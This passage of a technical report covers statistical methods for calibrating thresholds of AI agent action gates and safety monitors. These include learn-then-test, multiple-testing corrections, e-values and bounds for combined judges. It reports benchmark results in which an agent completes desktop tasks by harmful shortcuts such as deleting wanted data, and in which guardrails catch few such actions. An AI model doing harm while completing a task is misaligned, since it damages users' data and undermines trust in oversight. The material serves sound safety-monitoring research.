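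The choice of formula can decide whether a threshold passes. For harm at λ4, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value is the smaller of two bounds, 0.19 and 0.12, so λ4 cannot pass at δ = 10%. λ3 still can, because the larger of its two p-values is 0.012. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses a simpler formula as its main example, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) for R̂ below α, and notes that tighter formulas can find more of the acceptable settings. On the running log, the simple formula gives 0.45 for λ3 and 0.75 for λ4, so no threshold would pass (own calculations). With 0-or-1 losses, there is no reason to use anything but the exact binomial.

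Neither formula applies if the loss has no upper bound, such as the dollar amount stolen. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a p-value based on the normal approximation, which is valid only as the number of cases grows without limit. If thefts are rare and very large, an operator may have far too few cases for the approximation to be accurate.

### Correcting for the number of thresholds

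Each additional test is another chance to certify an unacceptable threshold. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, produce at least one about 39.5% of the time. The fourth step therefore has to correct for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, m, and certifies each threshold whose larger p-value is at most δ/m. Each unacceptable threshold then passes with probability at most δ/m. There are at most m of them, so the probability that any passes is at most δ. The tests do not need to be independent, which matters because every threshold is tested on the same log.

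With five thresholds and δ = 10%, the cutoff is 0.02, so only λ3 passes. λ4 would have passed if it had been the only candidate.

The Bonferroni correction also becomes stricter as the grid gets finer. With 100 thresholds, the cutoff would be 0.001, and λ3 would fail as well. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds treat nearly all cases alike and their p-values tend to be wrong together.

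Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first that does not pass. The procedure can certify an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

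For a single harm limit, the natural order is to test from the strictest threshold to the loosest, because harm never decreases as the threshold loosens. With two opposing limits, this order doesn't work. λ1 withholds too much, so the larger of its two p-values is above 0.999 and the procedure stops at once without certifying anything. Starting from λ5 also certifies nothing, because λ5 allows too much harm.

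An operator with an older log could use it to choose a testing order that starts in the middle, such as λ3, λ4, λ2, λ5, λ1. Here λ3 and λ4 pass at the 10% level and are both certified without any correction for multiple testing. The procedure then stops at λ2, which fails. If a misleading older log led the operator to test λ2 first, the procedure would certify nothing, but its error rate would still be at most 10%.

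The order in which thresholds are tested must not depend on the calibration data. An operator who sorts thresholds by their calibration p-values always starts with the smallest, which may be small only by chance. If 20 thresholds were all unacceptable and their p-values were independent, the smallest would be at or below 0.10 in up to 88% of logs (own calculation). Thresholds on one gate share their data, so the actual percentage would be lower, but the proof would still not apply.

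Another approach is to bound the estimation error at every threshold at once, as the grid bound at the end of the previous section does. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a refined version for multi-label image classification. They found that it was very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 cases, and that testing did better in all their comparisons.

### Two sequences from opposite ends

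Without an older log, the operator can run a separate sequence of tests for each limit. The harm sequence uses only the harm p-values and runs from λ1 towards looser thresholds, while the abstention sequence uses only the abstention p-values and runs from λ5 towards stricter ones. The operator gives each sequence half of δ and certifies the thresholds that pass both.

On the running log, each sequence therefore uses a level of 0.05. In the harm sequence, λ1, λ2, λ3 and λ4 pass, λ4 narrowly with a p-value of 0.043, and testing stops at λ5. In the abstention sequence, λ5, λ4 and λ3 pass, and testing stops at λ2. λ3 and λ4 therefore pass in both sequences.

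A threshold that breaks the harm limit can be certified only if the harm sequence wrongly passes the first such threshold it tests, which happens with probability at most δ/2. The same holds for the abstention limit and the abstention sequence, so the probability of certifying any unacceptable threshold is at most δ.

Giving each sequence the full δ would break the guarantee. Consider a gate with three thresholds and these true rates:

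| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed-harm rate | 1% | 2% | just above 5% |
| Abstention rate | just above 30% | 24% | 20% |

Only the middle threshold is acceptable. With 1,000 cases and each test sequence run at the 10% error level, the harm sequence nearly always reaches the loose threshold and the abstention sequence nearly always reaches the strict one. They wrongly pass these thresholds in about 8% and 9% of logs, respectively. The two errors seldom occur in the same log, so at least one occurs in about 15% of logs (approximate own calculation). This exceeds the permitted 10%, so some correction is necessary. Running each sequence at 5% brings the combined rate below 9%.

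The split can be unequal. An operator who expects the harm limit to be harder to certify could give 7% to the harm sequence and 3% to the abstention sequence, as long as they choose these shares in advance. Adding thresholds to the grid does not change the shares, so this method suits a fine grid much better than Bonferroni does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related method that starts several sequences at different points on the grid, tests each with the larger p-value, and gives each an equal share of δ. On this log, starting at λ1 and λ3 would also certify λ3 and λ4, because the sequence from λ3 would be tested at 0.05. But the operator would have to choose λ3 as a starting point before seeing the log.

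### Choosing a threshold, or refusing

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets both limits. The operator can therefore choose among them by any criterion, including one computed from the same calibration data. On the running log, the operator would pick λ4 for more automation or λ3 for less harm.

λ2 is no longer an option, although conformal risk control allowed it, because its abstention p-value of 0.26 is far above 10%.

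The procedure returns no threshold when none passes. Suppose the operator lowers the abstention limit to 25%. λ4 has an observed abstention rate of 24.0%, so it still meets both limits on the log, but its abstention p-value rises to 0.24 (own calculation), which is too high to pass. λ3 has an abstention rate above 25%, and λ5 allows too much harm. The operator therefore gets no threshold, although λ4 would have passed both conformal tests.

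The guarantee counts refusals as successes, so the 10% does not describe deployed gates alone, and neither does the average in conformal risk control. For example, if every threshold on the grid is unacceptable, then every threshold an operator deploys is unacceptable.

### What the stronger guarantee costs

High-probability control requires a margin between the observed rate and the limit. For a 5% limit on executed harm and a single test at δ = 10%, the largest number of executed harms that a log may contain is (own calculations):

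| Rule | Log of 1,000 | Log of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average only) | 49 | 499 |
| Exact binomial p-value | 40 | 471 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value | 37 | 460 |

The exact binomial test requires an observed rate of at most 4.0% with 1,000 cases and at most 4.7% with 10,000. The margin between this maximum and the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. With two opposing limits, the margin narrows the interval of thresholds at both ends.

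In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two guarantees on monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. Another model scores the safety of the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when this score drops below a threshold, just as an action gate withholds an action when its risk score is too high. They limited the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm, which corresponds to the gate's false-block rate. They set the threshold once with conformal risk control and once with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound.

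In one experiment, the monitor had to detect wrong solutions to math problems. The monitored models were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solved 26%. Both ways of setting the threshold kept false alarms within the limit. The conformal threshold caught more wrong solutions, and caught them slightly earlier, because it could raise alarms more readily. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the high-probability version is better when a single violation would do serious damage and there is enough calibration data.

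The study limits only one risk at a time. In a separate experiment, the researchers limited missed detections instead, and strict limits led to many false alarms, which were more frequent for Claude than for Mistral. An operator who needed both rates within limits would have to test them together, and might find no threshold that passes.

Score quality mattered more than the type of guarantee. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external scoring model with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. A better score widens the interval of acceptable thresholds, so improving the score may help an operator more than accepting a less demanding guarantee.

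### Gates with several thresholds

A gate may also need more than one threshold. The two-check gate from the previous section has a threshold λ1 for refusing an action and a threshold λ2 for asking the user. With 50 candidate values for each, there are 2,500 pairs to test, so the Bonferroni cutoff at δ = 10% is 0.00004. Fixed-sequence testing needs a single path through the pairs, and the right path is often unclear.

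Graphical testing is more flexible. The operator draws a graph with the candidate settings as nodes and arrows between them, then divides δ among the nodes. A setting passes if its p-value is at or below its share of δ. Its share then moves along the arrows to other settings, in proportions fixed in advance, which makes those settings easier to certify. Angelopoulos and colleagues took this method from medical statistics, where researchers use it for trials with a handful of outcomes. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with all of δ and each setting that passes transfers its whole share to the next.

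The five thresholds of the running log illustrate the procedure. Suppose the operator gives all 10% to λ3 before seeing the data. If λ3 passes, half of this moves to λ2 and half to λ4. If λ2 passes, its share moves to λ1, and if λ4 passes, its share moves to λ5. λ3 passes with a p-value of 0.0044, so λ2 and λ4 each receive 0.05. λ4 passes with a p-value of 0.043, so its share moves to λ5. Neither λ2 nor λ5 passes, so the procedure certifies λ3 and λ4.

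For two thresholds, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose two graphs:

- The fallback graph has one row for each value of λ1 and divides δ equally among the rows. Testing in each row begins with the λ2 values most likely to be safe, and a row that passes completely hands its share to the next row.
- The Hamming graph puts all of δ on one corner of the grid. It spreads outwards so that settings the same number of steps from the corner can receive equal shares, at least until the spread reaches the far edges.

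The Hamming graph works well if many settings near the corner pass. For an action gate, a corner is often a poor starting point, because the strictest pair withholds too many actions and the loosest allows too much harm. The operator would need to place some of δ in the middle of the grid, or use separate sequences for the two limits as before.

### The original experiment with two risks

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested graphical methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their system rejects any image it classifies as unlike the training data and returns a set of possible class labels for the rest. One threshold controls the rejections and the other the size of the label set.

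The researchers allowed the system to reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and allowed the label set to miss the true class for at most 1% of the images the system accepted. Both limits had to hold at once with 90% probability. The grid had about a million threshold pairs. Each of the 1,000 random splits used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for validation.

The graphical procedure violated the limits in about 10% of splits, which is roughly the maximum that δ = 10% allows, so it was not much more conservative than necessary. The system also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 images from ImageNet, a different image collection, so it could still detect unfamiliar images despite the limit on false rejections.

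The match with 10% is less precise than it looks. If the true miss rate is 1%, an estimate from 2,000 validation images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points (own calculation), so some splits must have appeared to violate or meet the limit by chance.

The task was also easier than choosing an action threshold because the system can always meet both limits by accepting every image and returning all ten labels. That output is useless, but it means the grid always contains a setting to certify. An action gate with limits on harm and abstention has no setting that is guaranteed to meet both. The experiment supports the claim that the error rate is correct for two risks at once, but it does not show how often an operator with opposing limits would be unable to certify any threshold.

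### Pareto Testing

The graph has to be drawn before the calibration data are seen, which is hard when a system has many settings that interact. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find a good order and the rest to test it:

1. Split the calibration data into a search set and a test set.
2. On the search set, measure every risk that has a limit and every other quantity to be minimised, such as computing cost. Keep the settings on the Pareto front, which are those that no other setting beats on every measure.
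3. Compute each remaining setting's larger p-value on the search set, and order the settings from the smallest to the largest.
4. On the test set, run fixed-sequence testing in this order at the full δ.
5. Among the certified settings, choose the one with the lowest cost.

The operator can search as thoroughly as they like, because the search doesn't use the test set. The testing order is fixed once the search ends, so the usual proof for fixed-sequence testing applies to the test set. For the two-check gate, the operator could set limits on harm and abstention and minimise the number of questions to the user.

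Angelopoulos and colleagues had already proposed splitting the data to learn the order in which to test settings. Their version looks for settings at which all the limits are about equally hard to meet. Pareto Testing also considers the quantities without limits in its search, so it avoids testing settings that are no safer than others and do worse on those quantities.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on BERT, a text model from 2018 that is small by current standards. They reduced its computation by dropping less important words from the input, stopping before the last layer, and removing parts of the attention mechanism, which relates words to each other. Each technique had its own threshold, and the grid contained 6,480 combinations. They limited the loss of accuracy, with δ = 10%, and minimised computation on five text-classification tasks.

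Pareto Testing needed the least computation of the methods with a guarantee, on every task and at every accuracy limit. A graphical test on the three-dimensional grid did well when the limit was tight but often needed noticeably more computation than Pareto Testing when it was looser. Ordering the settings by p-value alone was valid but led to more computation, because settings with similar accuracy can require different amounts. Methods that picked the setting with the least computation among those within the limit on the calibration data exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10%.

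In another experiment, the researchers limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected class. Pareto Testing again used less computation than the other methods. However, the full, unreduced model loses no accuracy and so meets both limits. As in the image experiment, the researchers did not test limits where a change that helps meet one makes the other harder to meet.

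The split also leaves fewer cases for the final test. Suppose an operator divides the running log into halves with the same observed rates, and the search puts λ3 first and λ4 next. In the test half, λ3's p-value rises to about 0.03, but it still passes. λ4 has 19 executed harms in 500 cases and a p-value of about 0.13, so it no longer passes at 10% (own calculations). For a gate with one threshold, the two opposing sequences are better because they use the whole log. The split is more likely to help when a gate has several thresholds and no obvious order.

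Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also show that an operator may switch at random between certified settings. If λ3 and λ4 both meet the limits, a gate that uses each for a random half of its actions also meets them, because its harm and abstention rates are the averages of theirs. An operator can therefore reach a rate between two points on a coarse grid, provided the choice of setting does not depend on the action.

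### Testing while labels arrive

All of these methods assume the operator fixes the size of the log in advance. Labelling is expensive, so an operator may want to check after every hundred cases and stop as soon as a threshold passes. With ordinary p-values, each check gives an unacceptable threshold another chance to pass, and the error rate can exceed δ.

E-values allow such repeated checks. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis, and 1 divided by an e-value is a valid p-value.

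One way to build an e-value is to imagine a bet against the claim that a threshold breaks the harm limit. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each case, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + b(α − L),

where L is the loss and b is the size of the bet. With α = 5% and b = 0.5, a case without executed harm multiplies the wealth by 1.025, and a case with executed harm multiplies it by 0.525. If the true harm rate is 5% or more, the bettor does not gain on average. A result called Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ by δ. The operator can check after every case and certify the harm limit when the wealth reaches 10, with an error rate of at most 10%.

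At λ3, where 3% of tasks end in executed harm, the wealth from this bet would reach 10 after roughly 500 cases and about 100 after all 1,000. Abstention needs a separate bet, and the operator uses the smaller of the two wealths in place of the larger p-value. With b = 0.2, the abstention bet at λ3 ends with a wealth of about 33, so λ3 passes both tests if the operator has chosen to test it first (own calculations).

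The betting test is weaker because it allows early stopping. The exact binomial test gave λ4 a p-value of 0.043, which is low enough to certify it at the 10% level. The betting test would not certify λ4, because even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the wealth to only 5.2 (own calculation).

Adaptive learn-then-test, described in *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025), builds on this idea by testing candidate settings in rounds. After each round, it drops the settings that look unreliable and tests the more promising ones in the next. It stops when it has found enough reliable settings or has run out of time, and it keeps the same guarantee as the version with a fixed log.

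In one example, an AI system schedules traffic on a wireless network. One setting controls fairness between users and another transmission power. The operator wants to keep the average delay for high-priority users below a limit, with an error probability of at most 10%, while using as little energy and time as possible for everyone else. With the same amount of calibration data, the adaptive method found much more efficient settings than the fixed version, which could not certify any delay limit below 7 milliseconds.

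Dropping candidates early would probably help an action gate less than it helps in the network example, where each setting needs its own measurements. In a fixed log of agent actions, the same harm label applies at every threshold that would have executed the action, so dropping λ1 saves no labelling. The operator saves labels only by stopping the whole test early. Dropping candidates would help more if each one needed its own live runs of the agent.

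## Dependence between harm and failure

The harm test and the abstention test use the same 1,000 tasks, so their results are related. A gate cannot both withhold an action and execute it, so a task that counts towards abstention never counts towards executed harm. Harm and failure are related less predictably, because an agent that does damage may fail the task, for example by misreading an instruction, or may complete it by taking a dangerous shortcut.

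"Dependence" can mean three different things here, and only dependence between calibration cases threatens the guarantees:

| Dependence between | Example from the log | Effect on the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses on one task | A withheld action does no harm | None |
| Tests of neighbouring thresholds | λ4 executes all 30 of the harmful actions that λ3 executes, plus eight more | None |
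| Calibration cases | Ten tasks are copies of one invoice | Can invalidate them |

If the log's observed rates were the true ones, the counts of executed harm at λ3 and λ4 would have a correlation of about 0.88 across new logs (own calculation). Angelopoulos and colleagues require any correction across thresholds to be valid however the p-values are related, and Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing both meet this requirement. Conformal risk control treats a case's losses at all thresholds as one unit, so it is also valid however those losses are related.

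Copied or related cases can make the exact binomial test pass a threshold too often. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are actually 100 invoices, each run ten times with the same result, and the true executed-harm rate is just above 5%. At δ = 10%, the test passes a threshold with at most 40 executed harms, which here means at most four harmful invoices out of 100. That happens in about 44% of logs, compared with 8% if the tasks were independent (own calculations), because the test treats the log as ten times larger than it is. Counting several steps from one run as separate cases can cause the same error.

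Copies can also break the average guarantee. As an extreme example, suppose every proposed action is harmful and the log contains one action copied 1,000 times. Conformal risk control sets the threshold just below that action's score, because the observed harm is then zero. If the next action's score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, it falls below the copied action's score half the time, so average harm is about 50%, whatever the limit.

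### Why the larger p-value is valid under any dependence

Fix one threshold λ. Let p_H be its p-value for harm, p_A its p-value for abstention, and p the larger of the two. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove that p is a valid p-value for the claim that λ breaks at least one limit. For two limits, the proof is:

1. Suppose λ is unacceptable. It then breaks at least one limit. Let p_j be the p-value for that limit.
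2. The larger p-value is at most u only if both p-values are. So whenever p ≤ u, it is also true that p_j ≤ u.
3. An event cannot be more likely than another event that always accompanies it, so P(p ≤ u) ≤ P(p_j ≤ u).
4. p_j is a valid p-value for a limit that λ really breaks, so P(p_j ≤ u) ≤ u.

The proof doesn't use the joint distribution of p_H and p_A, so they can be independent, identical or opposed. The proof also works for any number of limits, so an operator with five limits can test each at the full δ = 10% and certify λ if all five tests pass.

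Testing more thresholds requires a correction because each one is another chance to certify a threshold by mistake. Adding a limit requires no correction because it only gives λ another test to pass. A correction would be necessary if the operator wanted to certify thresholds that meet at least one of the two limits. The operator would then use the smaller p-value, which can be at or below u with a probability of up to 2u when both limits are broken.

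The p-values can even come from different logs. Abstention can be measured from scores alone, which are much easier to collect than the labels needed to measure executed harm. Suppose the operator also has the scores of 10,000 independent, unlabelled proposals from the same distribution, and λ2 withholds 29.0% of them, as it does in the labelled log. Its abstention p-value then falls from 0.26 to about 0.015 (own calculation). λ2 failed in the previous section only because of abstention, so it would now pass, even with the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.02. Unlabelled proposals would not help in the same way with a failure limit, because someone has to check whether each task succeeded.

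Many limits of the same kind are also easy to handle. An operator might limit the executed harm from payments, emails and file deletions to 2% of tasks each. All three p-values use the same log and the same limit, so the tool with the most executed harms has the largest p-value, and only that tool's count matters. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use this shortcut to limit the loss of accuracy in every class of a text classifier.

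Angelopoulos and colleagues limited three error rates at once in a system that finds, outlines and labels objects in photographs. The system has three thresholds, each of which can affect all three error rates. They chose certified settings that brought the labelling error as close as possible to its limit, which left the other two errors well within theirs. An action gate with only one threshold is even less able to bring every risk close to its limit.

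### What the larger p-value costs

The combined test can be much stricter than δ suggests. Suppose both true rates are just above their limits and the two tests are independent. Each passes by mistake with probability at most δ, so both pass with probability at most δ². With δ = 10%, the chance of false certification is about 1%.

The chance that both tests pass is even lower for harm and abstention. Withholding more actions leaves fewer that could do harm, so the two counts tend to move in opposite directions, and few logs have unusually low counts of both. With 1,000 tasks and true rates just above 5% for harm and 30% for abstention, both tests pass in roughly 0.4% of logs (own calculation).

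The operator cannot use this slack to loosen the tests. If the abstention rate is well below its limit and only harm is too high, the abstention test nearly always passes. The chance of false certification is then close to the harm test's own chance of passing wrongly, which can be nearly δ. The guarantee has to cover this case because the operator doesn't know the true rates.

An acceptable threshold also has to pass both tests, so it is certified less often than with one limit. If λ3's true rates equaled its observed rates, it would pass the harm test in about 97% of fresh logs and the abstention test in about 91%. It would pass both in 88% to 91%, depending on how the two results are related (own calculations).

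An alternative is to compute a separate upper confidence bound for each risk and compare each bound with its limit. For both bounds to hold together with 90% probability under any dependence, the operator can allow each a 5% chance of error. The chances of error add up to at most 10%, an argument known as a union bound. With 1,000 tasks and one fixed threshold, the largest counts that pass are (own calculations):

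| Method | Executed harms (limit 5%) | Withheld actions (limit 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger p-value | 40 | 280 |
| Separate bounds | 38 | 275 |

With five limits, each separate bound could have only a 2% chance of error, and the log could contain at most 35 executed harms. With the larger p-value, the maximum stays at 40.

In return, the separate bounds give a ceiling for each risk, so an operator can change the limits after seeing the results. The larger p-value can only be used to test whether λ meets limits chosen beforehand. The two opposing sequences in the previous section still have to split δ, because the proof for one fixed λ does not cover mistakes at different thresholds.

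### The chance of either outcome

A certificate that harm is at most 5% and failure at most 42% bounds each rate separately, so more than 42% of tasks could go wrong in at least one of the two ways. Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, call the separate rates individual risks and the probability of breaking at least one criterion the joint risk.

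The running log shows the difference once the tasks are also sorted by whether the agent completed them. At λ3 the counts are:

| | Completed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, harmless | 600 | 108 | 708 |
| Executed, harmful | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Withheld | 0 | 262 | 262 |
| Total | 621 | 379 | 1,000 |

Executed harm occurs in 3.0% of tasks and failure in 37.9%. At least one of the two occurs in 40.0% of tasks, less than the sum of 40.9%, because nine tasks count towards both. The agent completes 62.1% of tasks, but only 60.0% end in a harmless success.

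Without the table, an operator who knew only the two rates could still bound the rate of either:

max(H, F) ≤ P(harm or failure) ≤ min(1, H + F).

The lower bound is reached if every harmful task also fails, and the upper bound if none does. Here the range is 37.9% to 40.9%, which is narrow because harm is rare and the width cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. If both rates were 30%, the range would be 30% to 60%.

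Harm and abstention never occur on the same task, so the share of tasks with either one is always the sum of their two rates, which is 29.2% at λ3.

Harmful tasks can fail more or less often than other tasks, depending on which tasks are counted. Among executed tasks, 30% of the harmful ones failed, compared with 15% of the harmless ones. Among all tasks, 30% of those with executed harm failed, compared with 38% of the rest, because the rest include every withheld task. An assumption that harm makes failure more or less likely may therefore hold for one group of tasks but not the other.

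### One loss for both outcomes

An operator who wants to limit how often harm, failure or both occur can define a combined loss that is 1 if the task fails or the gate executes a harmful action, and 0 otherwise. At λ3 this loss is 1 on 400 tasks, and the exact binomial p-value for a limit of 45% is about 0.0008. The operator could instead certify separate limits that add up to 45%, such as 5% for harm and 40% for failure. The larger of the two p-values is then about 0.093, which only just passes at the 10% level (own calculations). The combined loss gives a smaller p-value because it accounts for the observed overlap between harm and failure and allows for sampling error only once.

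However, the combined loss is a poor basis for choosing λ. A withheld task already counts as a failure, so its combined loss is 1. If a looser threshold allows the action, the loss either stays at 1 or falls to 0. The rate of harm or failure therefore never rises as λ grows, and it is lowest when the gate executes everything (own derivation). The rate of harm or abstention also never rises, and it falls from 36.2% at λ1 to 25.7% at λ5. The combined limit is useful only alongside a separate harm limit. The operator can test both limits at the full δ and use the larger p-value.

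Weights can make harm count for more than a blocked task. If executed harm has a weight of 1 and a withheld action has a weight of 0.2, the average losses from λ1 to λ5 are 8.2%, 8.0%, 8.2%, 8.6% and 9.3%, so λ2 is the best choice (own calculations). Because this loss falls and then rises, the operator would need learn-then-test to certify a limit on it. A limit on the weighted loss still allows low abstention to offset high harm. For example, the observed loss at λ5 would be within a 10% limit, even though its executed harm is over 5%.

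### Agents that reach the goal and do harm

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests how often an agent completes an ordinary computer task in a harmful way. Its 45 tasks adapt 40 existing desktop tasks, keeping the instructions and changing only the files, settings or other data on the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The modified browsing history also includes other websites, so an agent that deletes everything fulfils the request but destroys data the user wanted to keep. Every task has a safe solution, and automatic checks record both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it broke a safety condition.

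The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran each task with and without a guardrail. The guardrail model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each action and allowed up to two revised proposals after a block.

| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Reached the goal, broke a safety condition | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 4.4% |

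Without the guardrail, the agent reached the goal in every run, so measuring only task success would have revealed no problem. Because all the harm occurred in successful runs, the share of runs with harm or failure equaled the harm rate plus the failure rate.

With the guardrail, harm fell by two runs out of 45 and failure rose by two, so the share of runs that ended in either stayed at 37.8%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had previously succeeded safely. These differences are too small to show much about how well the guardrail works. Its accuracy on single actions may explain why it changed so little. It classified 79.9% of 324 test actions correctly, but only 50.0% of those taken from the modified tasks.

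Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added hazards to their tasks, often making the unsafe route easier than the safe one, so the 37.8% figure does not estimate harm in ordinary use. They also started from tasks the agent could already complete, which helps explain why it never failed outright. The result still shows that harm and task success can occur together, so an operator cannot use a low failure rate as evidence of low harm.

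### Several judges with related errors

Dependence also matters when a gate combines several judges, which are models that each decide whether to flag an action. Suppose the gate withholds an action if any judge flags it. A harmful action then gets through only if every judge misses it, while a harmless one is blocked if a single judge raises a false alarm. Ray gives bounds for both rates that hold however the judges' errors are related. If judge i has miss rate m_i and false-block rate b_i, and there are k judges,

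max(0, m_1 + … + m_k − k + 1) ≤ combined miss rate ≤ the smallest m_i,

the largest b_i ≤ combined false-block rate ≤ min(1, b_1 + … + b_k).

For example, suppose one judge misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones, and another misses 15% and blocks 8%. The combined rates are (own calculations):

| | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
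| Miss rate | 0% | 3% | 15% |
| False-block rate | 8% | 12.6% | 13% |

The true miss rate could be 15%, rather than the 3% found by multiplying the judges' miss rates, if the weaker judge catches nothing that the better one misses. This is a plausible risk if both judges are similar language models reading the same text. With two judges, the best miss rate can occur together with the worst false-block rate, because the judges' errors on harmful actions need not resemble their errors on harmless ones. With three or more, the bounds remain valid, but Ray does not claim that both extremes can occur together.

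The judges in this calculation all check for the same kind of harm. If the judges check different rules, only those that check the broken rule count towards the miss rate. For example, a judge that checks for leaked personal data can't be relied on to catch a fraudulent payment.

An operator who can run all the judges on the same labelled log does not need these bounds. They can use the judges' highest score as the risk score s, so that the gate executes an action only if every judge scores it at most λ. The methods from the earlier sections then apply to this single score, and the log already reflects how often the judges err together. The bounds are useful mainly when the operator has only a separate error rate for each judge, for example from different vendors.

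### Methods that use dependence to tighten the bounds

Bonferroni and the union bound allow for the worst possible dependence between the errors. A method that estimates the actual dependence can use a smaller margin.

Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, compare such methods on a medical version of the threshold problem. A model predicts each cancer patient's chance of survival, and doctors want to select as many low-risk patients as possible while limiting the share who have an adverse event. One method draws a confidence band, a set of upper bounds that hold at all thresholds together. It finds the width of the band with a simulation called the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. Applied to executed harm, the simulation works roughly as follows:

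1. For each case and each threshold, compute how far the case's loss is from the average loss at that threshold.
2. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each case, and multiply all of that case's deviations by it. Using the same number at every threshold preserves the relation between thresholds.
3. Average the results at each threshold, divide by the standard error, and record the largest value.
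4. Repeat this many times. The value that 90% of the runs stay below is the number of standard errors to add at every threshold.

For executed harm at the five thresholds in the running log, the band's critical value is about 1.8, compared with 2.05 for Bonferroni (approximate own calculation). This lowers λ4's upper bound from just over 5.0% to 4.9%, so the band would accept λ4, which Bonferroni rejects.

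That acceptance is doubtful, however, because the band relies on a normal approximation. The band uses λ4's observed rate of 3.8%, which gives a standard error of 0.60 percentage points. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be 0.69 points, and the same margin of 1.8 standard errors would put the upper bound slightly above 5% (own calculations). Sesia and Svetnik warn that the approximation is not justified when the rule selects about 15 patients or fewer, and recommend finite-sample bounds in that case. A gate with thousands of executed actions can have a similar problem if very few of them are harmful.

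Sesia and Svetnik also found that learn-then-test often selected more patients than the bands did. Fixed-sequence testing needs a margin of only about 1.28 standard errors on a single path at δ = 10%, although noisy estimates can make it stop too early. A good testing order may therefore help a gate more than a precise estimate of the dependence. Their simulation covers one risk at many thresholds, but an operator could add abstention by using the same random number for both of a case's losses. The guarantee would still be approximate.

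Garatti and colleagues avoid the normal approximation by extending scenario theory, which bounds a decision's risk by counting the cases whose removal would change the decision. Fewer such cases give a lower risk bound. With two criteria, bounding each risk separately and combining the results with a union bound gives a rectangle of possible risk pairs, including the corner where both risks are near their maximum. Garatti and colleagues instead derive a single region for the pair, which can have a rounded edge that excludes this corner. The region holds for finite samples and gives a tighter upper bound on the joint risk than separate treatment does.

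The theory does not fit the usual action gate. It assumes a separate, independent dataset for each criterion, so the operator could not use the same 1,000 tasks for both harm and abstention. It also requires that the decision stay the same when new cases agree with it. A rule that allows 5% executed harm violates this condition, because new harmless cases lower the observed harm rate and can move the threshold.

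A rule that allows no executed harm in the log would satisfy the condition, because it sets λ just below the lowest score of any harmful action, and only a harmful action with a lower score can change that threshold. But even λ1 executes 12 harmful actions on the running log, so the rule would need a stricter threshold than λ1. It would then withhold at least 35% of actions, which exceeds the abstention limit of 30%.

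## Harm among executed actions, minimum automation, and when no threshold qualifies

The executed-harm rate is the share of all proposals that are executed and do harm, so a gate that rarely executes anything can meet a 5% limit even if most of what it executes is harmful. The selective harm rate is the share of executed actions that do harm. If a gate executes 6% of proposals and four in five of those do harm, its executed-harm rate is 4.8%, but its selective harm rate is 80%. An operator who wants to trust the actions an agent takes alone therefore needs a limit on selective harm. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) draws the same distinction. It recommends the executed-harm type of limit when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the selective type when only low-risk cases should go ahead.

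On the running log, selective harm rises from 1.8% at λ1 to 6.5% at λ5, but a stricter threshold does not always lower it. Suppose some injected payments look so routine that they get the lowest scores in the log. A threshold stricter than λ1 might execute only 100 actions, eight of them harmful, so selective harm would be 8%. It would fall to 1.8% at λ1, which executes another 550 actions, only four of them harmful.

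Selective harm is also a ratio of two averages, not the average of one loss per case, so conformal risk control does not apply directly. Learn-then-test needs only a valid p-value at each threshold.

### Two ways to test the ratio

The simplest test uses only the executed actions, at a threshold chosen before looking at the log. If the logged cases are independent, the executed ones are independent draws from the distribution of executed actions, so the exact binomial test from the section on learn-then-test applies to them. At λ3, 30 of 738 executed actions are harmful, so p = 0.14 for a limit α of 5% (own calculation).

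The alternative keeps every logged proposal. Let E = 1 if the gate executes the action and 0 otherwise, and define

Z = E × (Y − α).

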